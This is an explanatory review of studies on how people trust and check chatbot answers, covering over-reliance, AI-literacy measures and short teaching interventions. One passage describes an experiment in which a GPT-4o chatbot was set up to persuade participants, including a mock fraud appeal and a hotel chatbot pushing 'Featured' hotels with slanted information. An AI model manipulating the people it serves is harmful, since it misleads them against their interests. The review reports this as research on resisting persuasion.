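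| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as summaries now do in search engines. The results were much the same, so advice can have this effect even when people don't seek it out.

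With no money at stake, people without AI answered about 28% of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered about 9% correctly. The AI must have led some participants to give up answers that they knew or could have guessed. People with AI were also much more confident in their answers. In experiment 2, where the researchers measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

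People who had AI did somewhat better when money was at stake. They got more answers right in all three experiments with payments, and in two of them they also said "I don't know" more often. In experiments 2 and 3, they consulted the AI less often, though still for more than four of the six questions. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, but found no sign of this. They take the improvement as evidence that people can still use their own judgement when they have a reason to.

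A person gains money on average by answering a question only if they have a better than even chance of being right. Based on the averages from experiment 3, people without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, because they left many blank. People with AI would lose about 36 cents, close to the 30 pence they received for taking part.

Following the chatbot's advice may have been a sensible way to delegate, even though the advice was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the errors rule this out, but whether it is sensible to rely on advice depends on what a person has reason to believe about it. Nobody told the participants that this chatbot was bad at film trivia. GPT-5.5 and other leading models often got most of the six questions right when the researchers tried them, so someone who had used such a model for a year could reasonably expect good advice.

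The experiments do show that people failed to recognize a type of question that a model without web search is likely to get wrong. The researchers chose details too minor to appear in much online text. Someone who knows how models work or how they typically fail could know that they are less reliable on such details, and might have been suspicious of a confident answer about the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people when models fail would make them say "I don't know" more often again. They also didn't test advice that is usually right, in which case fewer "I don't know" answers would often be an improvement.

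### From one answer to the next

Chatbot users see many answers over time and form a view of what the chatbot can do. They could learn where it tends to fail this way, without being taught, but only if the answers they have seen are a good guide to the ones they haven't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize from the answers they have seen.

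Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and logical puzzles. People did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those.

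The predictions worked, which means that people generalise in regular ways. They seem to reason about a model as they would about a person. For example, they would expect someone who can do university physics to be able to do primary-school arithmetic, but not necessarily to know anything about Japanese literature.

The trouble is that a model's abilities need not be arranged like a person's. Vafa and colleagues express the consequence in a formula:

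performance in use = sum over all questions of (share of use that goes to the question) × (1 if the model answers it correctly, 0 if not).

A standard test fixes the questions in advance. In real use, people choose which questions to ask based on what they believe about the model, so a better model can perform worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees that the first model is limited will give it only arithmetic and get no errors. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

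Vafa and colleagues found signs of this effect with the models of the time. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little. But when mistakes were serious enough that it made sense to use a model only where it seemed very likely to succeed, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose for them, because people expected too much after seeing a few good answers.

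The researchers calculated this result from predicted changes in people's beliefs and did not watch anyone use GPT-4 for real work. Someone who uses the same model every day also sees far more than a single answer. Still, the result suggests a reason why experience may teach less than it seems to. Magnus had the same problem when he tested a chatbot on a well-known topic and then asked about an obscure one.

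### The cues people follow

People in these experiments judged answers by cues, most of which had little to do with whether the answers were right.

| Cue | What people do | Does it track correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Trust longer explanations more | No, in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues |
| Confident wording | Follow it closely | Only if it reflects the model's internal probabilities |
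| An explanation | Agree more often, especially if they feel they understand it | Hardly at all for factual questions, perhaps somewhat for worked problems |
| A conversational style | Find false health claims more credible | Untested, but there is no obvious reason why it should |
| Links | Feel surer, but usually don't open them | The pages can, if they are good and someone reads them |
| A contradiction in the reply | Agree less, but still most of the time | Yes, in the replies used by Kim and colleagues |
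| The same answer when asked again | Sometimes feel surer | Only partly, since a model can repeat an error |
| Success on a related question | Expect success on this one | Unreliably, according to Vafa and colleagues |

The two most useful cues in the table, contradictions and the contents of linked pages, take effort to find. People can notice length, tone and the presence of a link without reading closely. None of the cues requires knowing how the model works, although that knowledge might persuade someone to stop relying on the bad ones.

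Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. That is plausible, but their experiments compared giving people an answer with giving them none, so they can't separate the effect of fluent wording from the effect of being given any answer at all.

A person's general attitude to chatbots does not make their judgments reliable either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted a chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. User C, who accepts everything, shows the same pattern. Higher self-rated familiarity also went with lower accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that people misjudged how familiar they were.

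### What happens when errors are rare

Half of Theta's answers were wrong, as were half of the exam answers and nearly all of the film advice. Researchers need plenty of wrong answers to measure how people react to them. But OpenAI reported far lower error rates for real conversations with web search, so the balance of benefits and harms there differs from that in the experiments.

If Theta were right 90% of the time, and people reacted to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, they would end up with the right answer in 63% of cases when they saw only Theta's answer, 69% with links, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. Links alone did best when half the answers were wrong. Links with an explanation do better than links alone once Theta is right more than about 57% of the time, and an explanation alone does better than links alone above about 75%.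 Explanations therefore look harmful when half the answers are wrong and helpful when most are right, although they don't make people any better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the second case.

Someone who accepted every answer would score 90%, better than any of these groups. Participants given both an explanation and links would lose 18 points by rejecting right answers and 8 by accepting wrong ones. They rejected so many right answers partly because the researchers chose questions whose correct answers seem unlikely.

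These calculations assume that people would behave the same way with a better model, which is uncertain. After a long run of good answers, they might check even less. A better model's errors may also be harder to spot. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 made many mistakes that current models would not, and the remaining mistakes could contain fewer contradictions and come with more convincing arguments.

The experiments also removed two things that people often have in daily life, knowledge of the subject and the chance to look something up. Researchers deliberately picked questions that participants could not answer. The results for people who thought they could solve the exam problems suggest that someone who knows the subject, such as a plumber asking a chatbot about boilers, is in a much better position. Kim's participants could open links but not search, and Steyvers's trivia group was told not to look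 up the answers. Outside the laboratory, anyone can search, ask a friend or open a book. But most of Kim's participants did not open even the links they were given, and the people who would gain most from checking an answer often have not noticed anything wrong with it.

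## Studies comparing users who know more and less about AI

Two of the best-known studies comparing users who know more and less about AI seem to contradict each other. In one, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI were worse at estimating how well they had done with ChatGPT. In the other, people who knew less about AI were more eager to use it, which suggests that knowledge makes people more careful. However, the first study used people's ratings of their own knowledge, while the second mostly tested it, and neither study's main result shows whether people who know more are better at catching wrong answers.

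### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, an entrance exam for American law schools. The problems require no knowledge of law. In one, participants had to work out what follows from a short argument about fooling a lie detector.

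Each problem appeared next to a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o. Participants had to send at least one message per problem, and a button let them copy the whole problem to paste into the chat. They then chose an answer and rated their confidence on a slider. At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had answered correctly and rated their own AI literacy.

A second experiment offered a bonus of 50 pence for an accurate estimate and added a group that worked without AI.

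| | First experiment, with ChatGPT | Second experiment, with ChatGPT | Second experiment, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Problems solved, of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| AUC of their confidence | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT helped people solve more problems. ChatGPT alone solved an average of 13.7 problems over 100 runs, so people would have done slightly better by copying its answer every time. Participants in the first experiment guessed that it would have solved 17.7 alone, so they may have overestimated their own scores largely because they overestimated ChatGPT's.

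In the second experiment, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as people who used it. This result doesn't support Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which attributes the overestimate to AI. Fernandes and colleagues had found about twice as much bias in their first group, who used ChatGPT, as in 3,543 people who solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study. But the second experiment is a fairer comparison, because both groups took part in the same study and could earn the same bonus.

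### What each part of the literacy scale predicted

The literacy scale has 31 items, on which people rate their technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application of AI. The table shows how each part correlated with the results of people who used ChatGPT. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Each cell gives the figure from the first experiment, followed by the figure from the second. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

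| Self-rated | Problems solved | Overestimate | Average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | −0.06, −0.04 | 0.21\*, 0.20\* | 0.13\*, 0.21\* | −0.10, −0.21\* |
| Critical appraisal | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.10, 0.14\* | 0.25\*, 0.14\* | 0.03, −0.12 |
| Practical application | 0.06, 0.12 | 0.05, 0.09 | 0.24\*, 0.22\* | 0.05, −0.15\* |

People who rated themselves higher on any part were more confident but did not solve measurably more problems. Technical understanding, the part closest to knowing how the models work, was the only one linked to overestimation in both experiments. The link is weak. In the first experiment, someone whose self-rated technical understanding was one standard deviation above average would overestimate their score by about 4.3 problems, compared with 3.5 for someone with an average rating.

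The AUC column is the closest measure of how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment, none of the three parts was significantly related to AUC. In the second, people who claimed more technical understanding tended to have lower AUCs. This may be partly because people who put the slider near "certain" every time have little room to show a difference between right and wrong answers, but adjusting for average confidence only weakens the correlation from −0.21 to about −0.17.

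Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Boyes (2025), summarising the research for a knowledge-management website, makes the stronger claim that AI-literate users tend to over-rely on AI. But the correlations relate what people claimed to know to how sure they were, not to how often they followed ChatGPT's advice. The group without AI did not fill in the literacy scale, so it is not known whether people who claim technical understanding would have overestimated themselves just as much without ChatGPT.

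### What happened to the Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly at a task overestimated their performance, while those who did well underestimated theirs. Critics have argued that this Dunning-Kruger effect may be a statistical artefact. For example, some people score low partly through bad luck, and they will look overconfident if their estimates don't reflect it.

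To deal with this, Fernandes and colleagues used a model that separates a person's skill from their score:

chance of solving a problem = Φ(skill)

chance the person thinks they have = Φ((skill + bias) ÷ noise)

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability. Bias above 0 raises everyone's estimate. Noise above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle, because people have less information about how good they are. The Dunning-Kruger effect requires both bias above 0 and noise above 1.

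For the earlier sample without AI, the model gave a bias of 0.23 and noise of 1.78. With these values, someone skilled enough to solve 6.2 of the 20 problems would expect to have solved 8.8, and someone skilled enough to solve 16.8 would expect 15.1. For ChatGPT users in the first experiment, bias was 0.45 and noise was 1.01. With those values, the same two people would expect 9.6 and 18.5, so both would overestimate. In the second experiment, noise was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it.

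Fernandes and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI, but the weakest participants still overestimated themselves the most. In the first experiment, the 110 lowest scorers solved 10.8 of 20 problems on average and thought they had solved 15.3, while the 22 highest scorers solved 16 and thought they had solved 17.7. This is partly because someone who solved 16 can't overestimate by more than four. ChatGPT also brought people's scores closer together, so there were smaller differences in skill to misjudge. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how they were doing.

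People who claimed more AI literacy tended to overestimate themselves more, but they were no better at the problems. Aalto University calls this a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect, which is a misnomer because that effect is about skill at the task.

### Self-ratings and test scores hardly agree

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies, with 2,765 people in total, that compared self-ratings of AI knowledge with test scores. People who rated themselves higher did not reliably score higher: the correlation was 0.055, with a confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. The exact figure is uncertain because all three studies came from the same research programme and the correlation reported in the largest does not match its p-value.

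AI literacy tests agree with each other much better than with people's ratings of themselves. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), one of the three studies, found that scores on a new test correlated at 0.58 with scores on an existing one, but at only 0.04 with self-ratings.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, found slightly stronger but still weak correlations, between 0.07 and 0.24, between the self-ratings and test scores of 288 Taiwanese teachers. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but scored low, while another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average. Among the 186 teachers who had learned about AI before, 75 rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. No similar group appeared among the 102 who had not. A little training may make some people feel more knowledgeable than they are, or people who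 already feel knowledgeable may be more likely to sign up for it.

*The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports a negative correlation of −0.39, but it was not statistically significant, and the p-value implies a sample of only about a dozen students.

The wording of the questionnaires helps to explain the gap. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people rated how far they agreed with seven statements, including that they could skilfully use AI in their daily work and that they always complied with ethical principles when using it. The average rating was 5.17 out of 7. Someone could honestly give high ratings on these statements without knowing anything about how a language model produces text.

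Tests have problems too. The one described in *GLAT* (2024) has 20 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from tokens to copyright. Only 27% of students correctly chose the best description of a language model, about the proportion expected from guessing. Another question is about what to do with a chatbot's summary of a research paper. A high total could therefore reflect knowledge of how models work, knowledge of how they fail, or a habit of checking. Questions also become outdated. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) criticises an older test for implying that people are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems. Someone who has kept up with AI would lose a mark on that question.

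### Less knowledge, more willingness to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI tend to want to use it more. They tested people's knowledge in six of their seven studies. Most people expect the opposite result, and all 36 insurance executives whom the researchers asked said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

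In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on where AI is used, how it works, good practice and regulation. They then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, such as a poem, on a scale from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Ratings were about half a point lower for every ten additional questions students answered correctly. In another study of 401 people, those who scored lower on a different test reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months, even after the researchers accounted for general knowledge and readiness to adopt new technology.

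Tully and colleagues think that people with lower AI literacy are more likely to see AI as magical. If a program predicts which jokes people will find funny, someone who does not know how it works may feel that it has a sense of humour, while someone who does will think of pattern matching. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people with lower literacy scores found AI more magical and more often preferred it to a person for five tasks. But seeing AI as magical accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the link between literacy and preference. In another study of 1,000 people, the link was weaker, and seeing AI as magical, together with the awe people said it inspired, accounted for most or all of it.

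The last study provides better evidence for this explanation. The researchers gave some people tasks that seem to need human qualities and others tasks that don't. People with lower scores were keener on AI for the first kind of task, while people with higher scores were keener on it for the second. In the study of 1,000 people, those with higher scores also thought AI more capable and feared it less.

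These people may have chosen sensible uses for AI, or they may have felt that some jobs belong to humans. Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI but did not test whether people could judge its output. A student who never asks a chatbot for a poem avoids its good poems as well as its bad ones, so that choice does not show whether the student can tell them apart.

### Who catches wrong answers?

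Researchers have rarely given people a test of AI knowledge and then asked them to sort right answers from wrong ones. *GLAT* reports a similar study, in which 83 students with healthcare backgrounds interpreted charts of nurses' work during a simulation, first alone and then with a chatbot. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the AI test did 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot (p = 0.040), after allowing for their score without it and their skill at reading charts. Self-rated ChatGPT literacy did not significantly predict performance (−0.16). Skill at reading charts, a kind of subject knowledge, was a stronger predictor than the AI test (0.32). The researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's answers, so students with higher AI test scores may have asked better questions rather than caught more mistakes.

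*The Decision to Verify* did include wrong answers, but it relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge. Each of 199 people answered six questions with a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and they could search the web. One question was which investment firm had committed to a $5 billion India fund in 2025. No firm had, but the chatbot's wrong answer was BlackRock. People who said they were more familiar with AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, but those who felt more familiar with a question's topic did not.

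This seems to contradict the second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people who claimed technical understanding were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The tasks may explain the difference, since facts about investment funds are easier to look up than the answer to a logic problem. People who consulted a second AI source got more questions right, so familiarity with chatbots may have helped them find a better answer rather than see that the first was wrong.

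Scores on literacy tests have also been linked to how people respond to warnings. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations. People with higher test scores felt more confident about their decisions after seeing it. Those with lower scores lost more trust but did not become more confident. Knowledge may help people use a general warning to make a decision, though the confidence may have been misplaced.

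### Why the findings seem to clash

| | Measure of AI knowledge | What it was compared with | Result for people with more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rated technical understanding | Estimate of their own score | Larger overestimate |
| Tully and colleagues | Mostly tested | Willingness to use AI | Usually lower |
| *GLAT* | Tested | Performance with a chatbot | Better |
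| *The Decision to Verify* | Self-rated | Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | Better |

Self-ratings of AI knowledge hardly correlate with test scores, so people who claim to know a lot can be overconfident while people who do know a lot are choosy about using AI. The studies also measure different outcomes. Estimating one's own score takes calibration and spotting wrong answers takes discrimination, but being willing to use AI requires neither.

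Confidence could also produce the link that Fernandes and colleagues found between claiming technical understanding and overestimating one's score, because some people rate themselves highly on everything. If that habit correlated at 0.45 with each, the two would correlate at about 0.20, almost exactly as in the experiments, even if neither affected the other.

Experience is another possible confounder. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who used chatbots more often also rated their literacy higher (r = 0.41) and trusted chatbots more (r = 0.33). Those with higher literacy also tended to be younger, and the analysis of accuracy did not adjust for age or education.

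Education and wealth clearly affect the results of Tully and colleagues' comparison of 27 countries, which measured AI literacy with an index of AI skills, courses and jobs. In countries with twice the literacy score, the share of favourable answers about AI was about 6 percentage points lower, but the difference was less than 4 points after adjusting for life expectancy, schooling and income. The survey dates from late 2021, before ChatGPT, and a pattern across countries may not hold for the people within them.

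The lack of a significant link in the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues doesn't prove that knowledge is useless. Each person's AUC was based on only 20 answers, and this imprecision tends to hide real differences. The self-ratings also provide little evidence about people with deep, tested knowledge.

Even a strong correlation between tested knowledge and catching errors would not show which caused which. Sceptical people may both read more about AI and catch more errors, and people who catch a chatbot's mistakes may go on to find out why it makes them. Researchers have to teach some people, chosen at random, how language models work and compare them with the rest to find out whether this knowledge improves judgement.

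## Experiments that teach people how language models work

Some researchers have taught people how language models work and then observed what those people did with a model's output. These experiments are few, and most are small.

A lesson can make people reject more wrong answers because they have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because they have become more cautious about every answer. For example, someone who used to accept every answer may start rejecting a fifth of them at random. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to include right answers in the test and count how many of them people reject.

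### A five-minute video on next-word prediction

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closest to isolating the effect of learning how language models work. The researchers made three videos, each under five minutes long, and based their content on Dennett's three stances. In the machine video, a narrator explains next-word prediction with the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". A model uses words such as "favorite" and "summer" to predict what comes next, and may continue with "beach" one time and "mountains" another. The tool video covers what language models are useful for and how to word a request. In the companion video, the narrator compares talking to a model with talking to a close friend. A fourth group watched no video.

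The machine video does not mention false answers, so viewers would have had to work out for themselves that a probable sentence can be untrue. Chen and colleagues link this video to Dennett's physical stance, but an outline of next-word prediction is closer to his design stance.

In the first experiment, in November 2024, 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The companion video raised these ratings, but the machine video did not lower them. People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 compared with 4.47 on a seven-point scale). The videos left people with different beliefs, so this extra confidence can't have been justified for all of them. Viewers of the machine video also felt more able to get a model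 to do what they wanted than people who saw no video, although it gave no tips for doing so. This fits the overconfidence that Fernandes and colleagues found among people who claimed technical understanding, and in this experiment the video caused the increase in confidence.

The second experiment tested reliance. In August 2025, 604 new participants either watched a video or did not, then answered eight of Kim's hard factual questions with help from Theta, the made-up AI system. Theta explained every answer. Half of its answers were right and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. In one reply, Theta correctly answered that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then wrote that Jamaica had completely banned diving there, and then wrote that licensed companies offer dives.

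The videos did not measurably change how often people agreed with Theta overall. People agreed 75.8% of the time without a video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. They were also no more likely to agree with Theta when it was right. Across all groups, they agreed with 70.7% of right answers and 79.7% of wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

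The machine video did change how people reacted to contradictions. All groups agreed less with self-contradictory answers than with consistent ones (62% compared with 85%), but the gap was wider among people who had watched the machine video (57% compared with 87%). Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant.

But half of the contradictory answers were right, so people who rejected them were not necessarily catching errors. Across all groups, participants ended up with the right answer 45% of the time whether or not Theta had contradicted itself, so doubting contradictory replies did not improve their accuracy in this test.

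In ordinary use, a contradiction may be a better sign of a wrong answer. In Kim's original experiment, contradictions appeared only in explanations for wrong answers, and in a quarter of those. Even if that were typical, the machine video might not help. At the rates above, its viewers would accept about 80% of wrong answers, compared with 79% for all the groups together, because they were slightly more willing to accept answers without a contradiction. The difference may be chance, but it shows how extra trust in answers without a contradiction can offset the benefit of noticing contradictions.

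### More doubt about right and wrong answers alike

A lesson on how models work might help more if it also covered how they fail. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested such a lesson with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen of them spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text that described ChatGPT as a statistical model that predicts the next token, explained its main limitations and how to use it sensibly, and included screenshots of hallucinations. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

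The pupils then worked on eight mathematics puzzles written for younger children. Each puzzle came with a real reply from ChatGPT, and half of the replies were wrong. The pupils decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer or choose another.

| | Read the lesson | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.30 | 1.45 |
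| Correct decisions per 100, if 80 answers were right | 61 | 74 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The fall in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance, but the larger fall in right answers accepted was statistically significant. There is no sign that the lesson made pupils better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, pupils who had read the lesson would make about 13 fewer correct decisions per hundred. Pupils who took longer to decide also rejected more answers, both right and wrong.

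This result is weaker than it looks, partly because the sample was small. Puppart and Aru also removed five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. Pupils who skim a text may be the ones who accept whatever ChatGPT suggests. If so, removing them from only one group would make the lesson appear to cause more rejections, even if it had no effect.

Afterwards, pupils who had read the lesson felt better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not measurably better informed about its limitations, which the text also covered. They may have learned more about how ChatGPT works than about where it fails.

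Short texts have worked better with AI systems other than language models. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, as we would expect if people had become better at telling good outputs from bad ones. They also cite Chiang and Yin, who reduced overreliance by telling people that a system performed worse on data unlike what it had seen before.

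Simply telling people to be careful seems to do little. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI system, which the researchers gradually made worse. Telling people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) reached a similarly negative conclusion in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomized trial of that warning. Such warnings don't explain how a model works or where it goes wrong, so these results don't count against teaching people those things. But the results do suggest that a lesson will not help readers much if all they remember is that chatbots make mistakes.

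### Playing the part of a model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a game in which people spend about 15 minutes going through a model's training themselves. This is a more active way to learn than reading a text or watching a video. In the pre-training stage, players guess the next token, and a number called the loss goes up when they guess wrong. They then imitate example answers, as in the first part of post-training, and finally choose the better of two replies, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Short notes explain ideas such as hallucination.

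Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to play LLMimic or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o that tried to persuade them. One version asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another asked for money for no particular cause, to imitate a fraud. The third helped people book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured".

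The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower for people who had played the game (confidence interval 4% to 65%). This means a smaller percentage drop in the number of people persuaded. In the fraud scenario, for example, the chatbot persuaded 32.4% of those who had watched the history video, and 42% lower odds would reduce that to about 22%.

The experiment measured resistance to persuasion. It could not measure how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because a donation to charity is neither correct nor incorrect. The closest substitute is to compare the honest request with the fraudulent one, and persuasion fell for both. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to build a "general resistance" to manipulative and legitimate requests alike.

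They also see some encouraging signs. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity ($71.81 on average, compared with $62.54) and less to the fraudulent chatbot ($43.18, compared with $60.82). This comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who refused. Participants also knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

People who had played the game also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful (6.17 compared with 5.31), even though it was steering them towards particular hotels. The researchers had GPT-4o classify the chatbot's sentences by persuasion technique, and it found that 23.2% relied on slanted information and 15% on scarcity. The higher rating may therefore mean that players had become more trusting of a biased adviser.

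It is also unclear which part of the game made people harder to persuade. Besides covering the stages of training, the game included examples of manipulation and gender stereotypes, showed how models use emotional appeals, and had players produce persuasive messages about losing weight. Someone who has just written such messages may recognise persuasive techniques without understanding tokens. The game raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion. Real knowledge may still have helped, because self-ratings hardly correlate with test scores. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the game and after the history video, so a loss of trust can't explain the difference between the groups.

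### A workshop with practice

Knowing why a chatbot fails may not help people much if they don't know what to do next. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop in a French middle school for pupils mostly aged 13 to 15. Two hours is long for this kind of research, although one trial gave doctors a 20-hour course. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, they then practised with prompts, the instructions people type into a chatbot. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and improved the prompt if necessary.

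Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Nobody told the pupils this. For each problem, they decided whether to use the prompt, judged whether the chatbot's reply was correct, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote their own answer. Clerc and colleagues compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not.

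| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Discrimination between prompts (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Asked a further question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The measure d′ is 0 for someone who accepts complete and incomplete prompts equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The workshop group had a higher average d′, but the difference was not statistically significant. There is good evidence that the workshop group was more cautious about prompts, but only weak evidence that it was better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones.

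The pupils' judgements of the replies are more promising. In both groups, these judgements depended on whether the prompt was complete, but significantly more so in the workshop group, where the odds ratio was about 2.5 times as large. Complete prompts usually produced good replies and incomplete ones poor replies, so the workshop seems to have helped pupils tell good replies from bad. This is the best evidence that a lesson about chatbots can do so.

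This evidence is still indirect, because the analysis used the completeness of the prompt as a stand-in for the quality of the reply. A pupil could do well by distrusting the answer to a vague question without finding any mistake in it. That is sensible, but it would not expose an invented reference in reply to a clear question. Pupils judged a reply for every problem, but the analysis covered only the cases where they had accepted the suggested prompt. The workshop group had rejected more of the incomplete prompts, so the analysis compared different sets of cases in the two groups.

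The school's timetable determined which classes got the workshop, so pupils were not randomly assigned, and nobody measured how good they were at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less keen than the others, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective.

How pupils acted on their suspicion may matter as much as the suspicion itself. Among pupils who accepted an incomplete prompt, those who asked more follow-up questions wrote better final answers, but only in the workshop group. Only control pupils did worse when they replaced a complete prompt with their own wording. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop strengthened the link between noticing a problem and acting on it. That is plausible, and it would make the practice more important than the explanation of how models generate text. Testing this would require teaching the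 two parts to different pupils.

### Teaching where a model fails

Another approach is to leave the mechanism out and teach people which questions a model gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, describe a procedure for this in four stages:

1. Researchers run a model on questions with known answers and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong.
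2. Software looks for what the wrong ones have in common and describes it in plain language, for example as "linear equations in one variable".
3. People learn a guideline based on each description, such as not to use the model for those equations, and practise applying it.
4. Researchers test whether the people have benefited.

In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried the whole procedure with GPT-3.5 and a large collection of multiple-choice questions. The people they taught did not answer more questions correctly with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues checked each stage for a fault that could explain this.

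One possibility was that the model's errors followed no pattern. To check this, they used two measures for any group of similar questions:

coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A pattern with low coverage is too rare to be worth remembering, and teaching people one with a low error ratio makes them distrust too many right answers. Stringham and colleagues chose a minimum error ratio of 0.5, meaning that the model gets at least one question in three wrong. By this standard, the patterns worth teaching about GPT-3.5 included every mathematics subject in Mozannar's collection and two health subjects that accounted for 36.7% of its errors on health.

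The results for a better model are less encouraging. On a separate set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, five patterns accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors, but only one pattern met the standard for GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still get no warning of almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Lowering the standard would cover more errors, but people would also reject more right answers.

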